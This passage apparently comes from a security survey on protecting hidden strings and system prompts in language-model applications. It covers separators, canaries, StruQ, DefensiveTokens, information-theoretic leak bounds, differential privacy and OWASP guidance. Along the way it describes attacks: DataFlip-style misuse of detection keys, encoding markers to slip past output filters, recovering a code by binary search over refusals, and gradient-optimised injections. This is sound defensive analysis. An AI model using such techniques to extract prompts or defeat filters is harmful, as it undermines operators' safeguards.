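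$$\text{HMAC}_K(\text{"END:"} \,\|\, t \,\|\, s \,\|\, n)$$

Someone who obtained the three other values would then still be unable to calculate the marker without $K$.

The ordinary hash is already enough against most attackers, because an outsider cannot predict a properly generated 16-byte nonce. Someone who reads the values in a log after the request could calculate only a separator that is no longer in use. The keyed hash matters if an attacker can learn the nonce before the malicious text reaches the model, or if a programming error makes the nonce predictable. Neither hash stops a model from repeating its separators on request, because the separators are in the model's input either way.

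*FATH* (2024), short for "Formatting Authentication with Hash-based tags", protects an application through the way it formats the user's instruction and the outside text, without retraining the model.

A tag in a prompt provides less security than the word "authentication" can suggest. In ordinary cryptography, a program recalculates a message's tag with a secret key and rejects the message if the result is different. A language model does no such calculation. It treats the tag as part of the text, and an injected instruction may be able to refer to the tag as DataFlip refers to a key. Software outside the model can check a tag in the answer exactly, but that check shows only that the model wrote the tag, not whose instruction led it to.

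### Canaries as leak detectors

An application that uses fresh separators can also use them as canaries to detect leaks. The software in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* includes a function that searches the model's answer for the two markers and reports which have leaked. A 96-bit marker is extremely unlikely to appear in an answer by chance, so a match is strong evidence that the model copied it from the prompt.

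Finding no match is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked. An exact search would miss a marker that the model had encoded or broken up with extra symbols, which is how Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito defeated an output filter. The attacker could also ask for the operator's instructions without any boundary markers. An attacker who doesn't know the markers can describe them by their position or appearance. A model that paraphrases its instructions may also reveal their substance without including a marker.

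Detection also has to happen before the answer reaches the attacker. The paper's function reports a leak but doesn't block the answer, and the paper leaves filtering to future work. A filter would have to hold back at least part of a streamed answer, or the user could read the first half of a marker before the filter recognised it.

### Tokens the attacker knows but cannot send

Some defences don't need a secret string. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker knows the prompt and its exact format. It marks the boundary between instructions and data with reserved tokens, and makes sure that nothing in the data can produce those tokens.

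A program called the front end receives the instruction and the data separately. It deletes any text in the data that the tokenizer would turn into a reserved token, and repeats this until nothing changes, because deleting one such string can create another. For example, if XYZ were such a string, deleting it from XXYZYZ would leave XYZ. The front end then puts the real reserved tokens in place.

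Filtering alone would not stop the model from following an ordinary instruction in the data, so Chen and colleagues trained it to respond only to the instruction in the proper place. Half of the training examples were normal. In most of the others, they added a second instruction to the data, sometimes after a false answer and imitation delimiters, and trained the model to ignore it.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded with and without StruQ.

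| Attack | Llama-7B, no defence | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, no defence | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer and new instruction with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| The same with slightly altered delimiters, best version | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Text that another language model refined over many attempts | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised with the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

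The first two rows show what the filter and the training each contribute. The filter removes the real delimiters, and Chen and colleagues say that attacks using those delimiters would work without the filter. Altered delimiters pass through the filter, but the tokenizer encodes them as ordinary text, and the model has learned to ignore them. The defence had little effect on the quality of normal answers.

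The main weakness is the attack in the last row, which searches for text that makes the model follow an instruction in the data, without imitating the boundary. It needs the model's weights and about 256,000 queries for each document. Keeping the reserved tokens secret wouldn't prevent it, because the attacker doesn't need to write them.

The filter also has to account for how the tokenizer encodes text, since the same characters can be encoded in more than one way, as in the Qwen3 example. The operator has to check that untrusted text never becomes a reserved identifier, including text from a tool or from earlier in the conversation. StruQ also requires an application that can send instructions and data separately, so it doesn't suit an ordinary chatbot, where users mix the two in one message.

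Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, also assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence. They add five tokens to the start of the input. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model reads in place of a word. They train only these five vectors, about 20,000 numbers in total, and not the model's weights, so that the model ignores instructions in the data. A developer who doesn't need the protection can leave the tokens out.

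No ordinary word is likely to have the same effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers in a trained vector are on average more than 100 times as large as those in an ordinary token's vector. In a test with 31,000 examples, the five tokens reduced the average success rate of handwritten attacks on four models from 27% to 0.24%. A written reminder to ignore instructions in the data left the rate at about 27%.

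The attacker may know these vectors but cannot change or remove them. Sending an extra copy would probably help little, since the tokens make the model more resistant to injected instructions. However, an attacker who could insert the delimiters around the data might still disguise data as an instruction, so the operator still needs a filter such as StruQ's.

DefensiveTokens have the same main weakness as StruQ, which is malicious text optimised using the model's gradients. When the attacker also used the published vectors, attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time on average, compared with 95.2% without the tokens. With the tokens, the success rate ranged from 25% on Llama-3.1-8B to 74% on Qwen2.5-7B.

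## Under what assumptions does a hidden string stay secret?

A hidden string stays secret if nothing the attacker observes depends on it. Few systems meet this condition, because operators usually add text to a model's input to change what the model does. The alternative is to make the string hard to guess, limit what each answer can reveal, and replace the string before the attacker has learned enough to recover it. If the string serves as a check, such as a detection key, the operator must also ensure that an attacker can't use it without learning it.

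| Condition | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|
| Even the attacker's best guess is very unlikely to be right | The attacker guesses the string without any leak, for example from a public list of 84 separators |
| Each answer can reveal only a few bits | A single answer may contain the whole string |
| The attacker gets a limited number of answers | Small leaks add up |
| The operator renews the string in time | Evidence from old answers still applies to new ones |
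| Nothing observable depends on the string (makes the three conditions above unnecessary) | Traces remain even in polite refusals and harmless answers, as with suppressed digits |
| The attacker's text cannot refer to the string (only for strings that serve as a check) | The attacker makes the model use the string, as in DataFlip |

### The most an observation can reveal

Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, study how to derive cryptographic keys from fingerprints and other irregular data. They measure a secret $A$ by its min-entropy, which depends only on its most likely value:

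$$H_\infty(A) = -\log_2 \max_a \Pr[A=a]$$

Seven capital letters picked uniformly at random have a min-entropy of 32.9 bits. If people choose the secret and one in 1,000 picks the same password, the min-entropy is at most 10 bits, however many other passwords are possible.

Once the attacker has made an observation $B$, the relevant quantity is the average min-entropy:

$$\tilde{H}_\infty(A \mid B) = -\log_2 \, \mathbb{E}_b\Big[\max_a \Pr[A=a \mid B=b]\Big]$$

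This is the chance that the attacker's first guess is right, averaged over the possible observations and then converted to bits with a logarithm. Taking the average before the logarithm makes a large difference. In an example from Dodis and colleagues, an observation reveals a 1,000-bit secret completely half the time and reveals nothing about it otherwise. The attacker can therefore name the secret at least half the time, and this measure gives slightly less than 1 bit. Averaging the remaining bits instead would give 500, which would make the secret seem very safe.

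If $B$ has at most $M$ possible values, then

$$\tilde{H}_\infty(A \mid B) \geq H_\infty(A) - \log_2 M$$

The proof is short. The attacker's chance of success is a sum with one term for each observation:

$$\sum_b \max_a \Pr[A=a,\, B=b]$$

Each term is at most the chance of guessing the secret without any observation, so $M$ observations multiply that chance by at most $M$. The bound holds for any model, attack and amount of computing power.

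### A 33-bit key and a paragraph of text

A series of $k$ yes-or-no answers has $2^k$ possible outcomes, so an attacker who sees them has at most a $2^k/26^7$ chance of naming the seven-letter key. This is about 1 in 7,700 after 20 answers and 53% after 32. After 33, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the attacker. An attacker could reach the bound if the model truthfully answered whether the key comes before a given string in alphabetical order, because each answer would halve the list of candidates.

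The table shows how many yes-or-no answers an operator could allow before the attacker's chance of recovering the secret might exceed one in a million, and how many could reveal the whole secret.

| Uniformly random secret | Answers allowed at one in a million | Answers that could reveal everything |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | None, since a blind guess is already better | 14 |
| 8 digits | 6 | 27 |
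| 7 capital letters | 12 | 33 |
| 7 letters (either case) or digits | 21 | 42 |
| 96-bit separator | 76 | 96 |

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 100-token paragraph of free text can carry about 1,500 bits, enough for 45 keys of this kind. The bound then gives no protection, and secrecy depends entirely on how the model behaves. An operator who wants the guarantee has to restrict the output, for instance by letting the application show only one of four fixed messages. Each message can then reveal at most two bits, but the application can't converse with its users.

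The count $M$ must include everything the attacker observes, not just the words. If the attacker can also tell a fast response from a slow one, a yes-or-no answer has four possible outcomes, and 17 queries could reveal the key instead of 33. Cache isolation therefore matters even for an application with very short answers. Returning five 16-bit logprobs would let each response carry up to 80 more bits.

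A refusal can also reveal information about the hidden string. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, consider a service that refuses whenever its answer would leak the system prompt. An attacker can ask the model to repeat a guessed prompt and conclude from a refusal that the guess was at least partly right. Suppose the secret is a four-digit code and the service blocks every answer that contains it. An attacker could identify the code among the 10,000 candidates in at most 14 requests by asking the model to repeat half of the remaining candidates each time.

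PromptKeeper replaces a leaking answer instead of refusing. It calculates the average logprob of the answer's tokens and compares it with typical values for answers written with and without the system prompt. If the answer seems to reveal the prompt, the service generates a new answer from a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions. Jiang and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell the new answer from one that never leaked. Their claim seems too optimistic for prompts that strongly affect the assistant's answers. If the real prompt makes the assistant talk like a food critic, a sudden change to a neutral voice would show that the service had switched prompts.

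### Renewing the secret

Renewal makes old answers worthless. A 96-bit separator has about $7.9 \times 10^{28}$ possible values. Suppose an attacker sends a billion messages with a million guesses in each, and the server generates a new separator for every message. The chance that any guess is right is at most

$$\frac{10^9 \times 10^6}{7.9 \times 10^{28}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-14}$$

This holds even if the model later reveals every separator in full, whereas one such answer would make a fixed separator useless.

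A renewed 33-bit key can also last longer than a fixed one. If the attacker can try only one value per request, each attempt has a 1 in 8 billion chance of success, regardless of what earlier answers revealed. But with a million guesses per message, the attacker would need only about 8,000 messages on average, so a separator needs the extra length.

Operators can easily replace separators and canaries, which have no meaning outside the prompt. They can replace a leaked password with some effort, but not a user's medical history or Social Security number.

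### When each answer leaks a fraction of a bit

For free text, the average amount an answer reveals may be more useful than the number of possible answers. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If a secret has $K$ equally likely values and each answer carries at most $I$ bits about it, an attacker who accepts an error rate of $\eta$ needs at least

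$$N \geq \frac{(1-\eta)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

answers. For the seven-letter key and an error rate of 10%, this comes to $28.6/I$, or about 2,900 answers if each one leaks 0.01 bits. For yes-or-no answers, the min-entropy bound is stricter. Fano's inequality requires only 29 answers, but after 29 answers the attacker's chance of success is still at most 6.7%.

The limit on $I$ has to hold whatever the attacker already knows. For example, an attacker who has the first three digits of a suppressed four-digit code can learn far more from each random number. Kaneko and Baldwin also state a more general theorem for attackers who adapt their questions. That theorem uses the largest leak for any question, measured before the attack begins, so an attacker whose questions become more revealing could do better than it allows.

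The general theorem can also overstate the number of answers needed. It gives a minimum of $\log_2(1/\eta)/I$, which is about ten for an error rate of one in 1,000 and a leak of one bit, but a single truthful answer settles a yes-or-no question without error. Operators should therefore use the version with $K$ possible values.

Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments show how much extra information can help attackers. Across seven models, attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answers, about 100 when they also had logits, and a few dozen when they could read the model's full reasoning. These figures combine attacks on system prompts with two other kinds of attack. A system prompt counted as extracted when the recovered text reached a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.80, so that text could still contain errors. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated how much each answer revealed about whether an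 attack would succeed, not about the hidden text, so the experiments don't test the formula for a secret key.

### Differential privacy for a model's context

Differential privacy limits how much one protected item can change the probabilities of a system's outputs. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, apply it to in-context examples, which are solved cases that an operator puts into a prompt to show the model how to do a task. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two sets of examples that differ in one example. A randomised system $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

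$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_1) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_2) \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit. The same definition can apply to two contexts that differ only in a hidden string. If $\delta$ is zero, one answer can multiply the attacker's odds on any value of the string by at most $e^\varepsilon$.

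With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one answer changes the odds by at most about 10.5%. The values of $\varepsilon$ add up over repeated queries, so 100 queries can change the odds by a factor of up to

$$e^{100 \times 0.1} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

For a four-digit code, this could raise the attacker's chance of identifying the secret from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. For the seven-letter key, it would still be at most about 1 in 365,000. The same guarantee can therefore be nearly worthless for the code and adequate for the key. These are worst cases, and a typical set of answers would probably reveal less.

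Choi and colleagues examined two existing methods that provide such guarantees. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the system divides the private examples into separate groups, runs the model once with each group and counts the results as votes. It adds random noise to the counts and returns the answer with the highest total. One private example can change only one vote, and the noise hides that change. For free text, the system turns the groups' answers into vectors, averages them and adds noise to the average. It then returns the closest match from a set of answers written without the private examples.

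Neither method is suitable for protecting a secret system prompt. Both work because no single example has to be in every group, but the operator's instructions would have to be in every run of the model.

### Auditing the guarantee

ContextLeak checks how much a system leaks in practice. The auditor adds a canary to the private examples in a randomly chosen half of the runs, sends a query designed to reveal it, and tries to tell from each output whether the canary was there. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means complete leakage. If TPR is the share of canaries that the auditor detects and FPR is the share of false alarms, the estimated lower limit on $\varepsilon$ is

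$$\max\left\{\ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}},\; \ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}\right\}$$

If an auditor detects 90% of canaries with a 10% false alarm rate, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, ignoring sampling error and the allowance $\delta$. A claim that the system has an $\varepsilon$ of 1 would then be wrong.

Choi and colleagues audited two protective instructions and a filter that used GPT-5 to check answers for private data. The filter stopped a conventional injection attack that asked for the data itself. Their own query only had to make the model answer differently when the canary was present, and it fully revealed whether the canary was there despite all three defences on every model tested. Because the auditor already knew the canary, this result shows how well an attacker could confirm a guess but doesn't show how easily one could recover an unknown string.

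The two methods with formal guarantees leaked more as $\varepsilon$ increased, as expected, but they also reduced quality. Noisy voting reached most of its achievable accuracy at a measured $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4. Allowing more leakage beyond that hardly helped, and accuracy stayed below that of an ordinary prompt even with no noise. Dividing the examples into groups itself lowers accuracy, because each run of the model uses only some of them. For free text, quality was low at every setting.

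### Protecting marked words

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, protect particular words in a document while a model paraphrases it. At each step, the system runs the model on the document with and without the sensitive words. It then blends the two distributions for the next token:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{private}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{public}}$$

The system picks the largest $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that keeps the blend within a set distance of the public distribution. It can set separate limits for names, dates and other kinds of data, but each kind requires an additional run of the model.

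The experiments tested the method on European court cases, using paraphrases of up to 900 tokens. The attacker had the redacted document and five candidates for the missing words. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the original document, where 1 is the best possible value. The table includes DP-Prompt, an earlier method that limits the range of the logits. The last column gives the results for one of the attacks tested.

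| Method | Perplexity | Correct guesses (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Paraphrase after removing sensitive words | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29.3% |
| DP-Prompt, most readable setting | 4.26 | 56.7% |
| DP-Prompt, same range with more randomness | 8.44 | 28.7% |

DP-Fusion was much better than DP-Prompt but barely better than removing the sensitive words. Thareja and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the small number of sensitive words in these documents, and they found a larger advantage in medical texts that contained more of them.

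The formal guarantee is also weak. The leak grows with every output token, and the reported $\varepsilon$ ranged from 16 to 66. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 16 allows the attacker's odds to change by a factor of almost 9 million, which is no real limit with only five candidates. The test results are therefore better evidence of privacy than the guarantee. Both also depend on marking the sensitive words correctly, and a standard tool missed 3.9% of them.

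An operator can keep the total privacy loss from growing by using the private data only once. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to generate synthetic text that keeps the general patterns of the private records but contains none of them. A model can then answer any number of questions from the synthetic text without revealing more about the originals. This could work for a collection of patient records, but synthetic text can't replace a particular password or one user's calendar. For contexts of about a million tokens, *DP-MIND* (2026) finds fundamental problems with the scale, quality and efficiency of earlier methods and proposes a new one.

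### Training answers not to depend on the secret

Output invariance would remove the leak instead of limiting it. The model's answers would have the same probabilities whatever value the secret had. For every question $x$, answer $y$ and pair of values $s$ and $s'$,

$$\Pr[y \mid x, s] = \Pr[y \mid x, s']$$

This is differential privacy with both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ equal to zero, so an attacker would learn nothing from any number of answers.

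Fairoze and colleagues think developers could train a model this way for a small, well-defined set of secrets, so that it produces the secret as often as any other number. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) provides some evidence that such training is possible. It reports that training less than 0.1% of a model's parameters made its random numbers much more varied. Ordinary training has the opposite effect. In all 15 usable pairs of models in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), the model trained to follow instructions chose numbers less uniformly than the model it was trained from.

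The model's numbers don't have to be uniform, though. A model that always answers 7 leaks nothing, as long as it still answers 7 when the secret is 7. Making the secret appear at the normal rate is not enough, because the secret might still affect the order of the model's other numbers or, as in the test with every digit removed, the length of its answers. Developers would need to train and test for all such traces.

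When a secret is in natural language, nobody knows how to list all the values across which the model's answers should stay the same. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that training on enough examples might generalise, but this is untested. Stricter instructions didn't keep the answers the same in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, where they mostly just reversed the clue.

Fairness research faces a similar problem. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) aims to train models whose advice doesn't change with a person's demographic group. The conclusions, recommendations and tone must be similar, but the text can differ. The paper notes that there is no general way to extract these features from free text. Secrecy is a stricter goal because an attacker can use any difference in the text, even one that doesn't affect the quality of the advice.

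Invariance also prevents the model from using the secret in anything the attacker sees. This is acceptable for a card number that the model only passes to a payment program, but not for a system prompt, whose purpose is to change the answers. Jiang and colleagues note that the only way to keep a system prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model.

### Keeping the secret out of the context

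Ordinary code can check many secrets without including them in the model's input. Suppose a program stores the seven-letter key and compares it with what a user types. An attacker can then learn only whether each guess is right. The chance of finding the key within 33 guesses is about 1 in 243 million, whereas 33 freely chosen yes-or-no questions could reveal it with certainty. The program can also block the user after ten attempts. It has to take the same time to reject every wrong key, or its response times could reveal how many letters were right.

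OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, recommends this kind of separation in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords, access keys and database details in systems the model can't access directly. It expects attackers to work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application and observing its answers, even if the exact wording never leaks.

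In one of OWASP's examples, the system prompt of a bank's chatbot states a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000. OWASP warns that an attacker who learns these rules could get around them. But an attacker gains little by reading the limits if the bank's own software enforces them. OWASP therefore considers the main risk to be an application that relies on the model to decide who may do what, and it wants operators to make those decisions in predictable software that they can audit.

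Moving a password out of the prompt doesn't stop an attacker from misusing what it unlocks. An injected instruction could tell an assistant to make a payment, and the payment program would then supply the password. The attacker would be using a secret without knowing what it is, much as DataFlip does. The program must also check that this user is allowed to make this payment.

Code can check a password or a spending limit, but a model needs private facts in its context to write a tactful letter about someone's illness, and those facts can influence everything it writes. Separators and detection keys also have to be in the input to work. When an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that writes to a landlord would then have no access to the user's medical records, though anything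 it needed for the letter could still leak.
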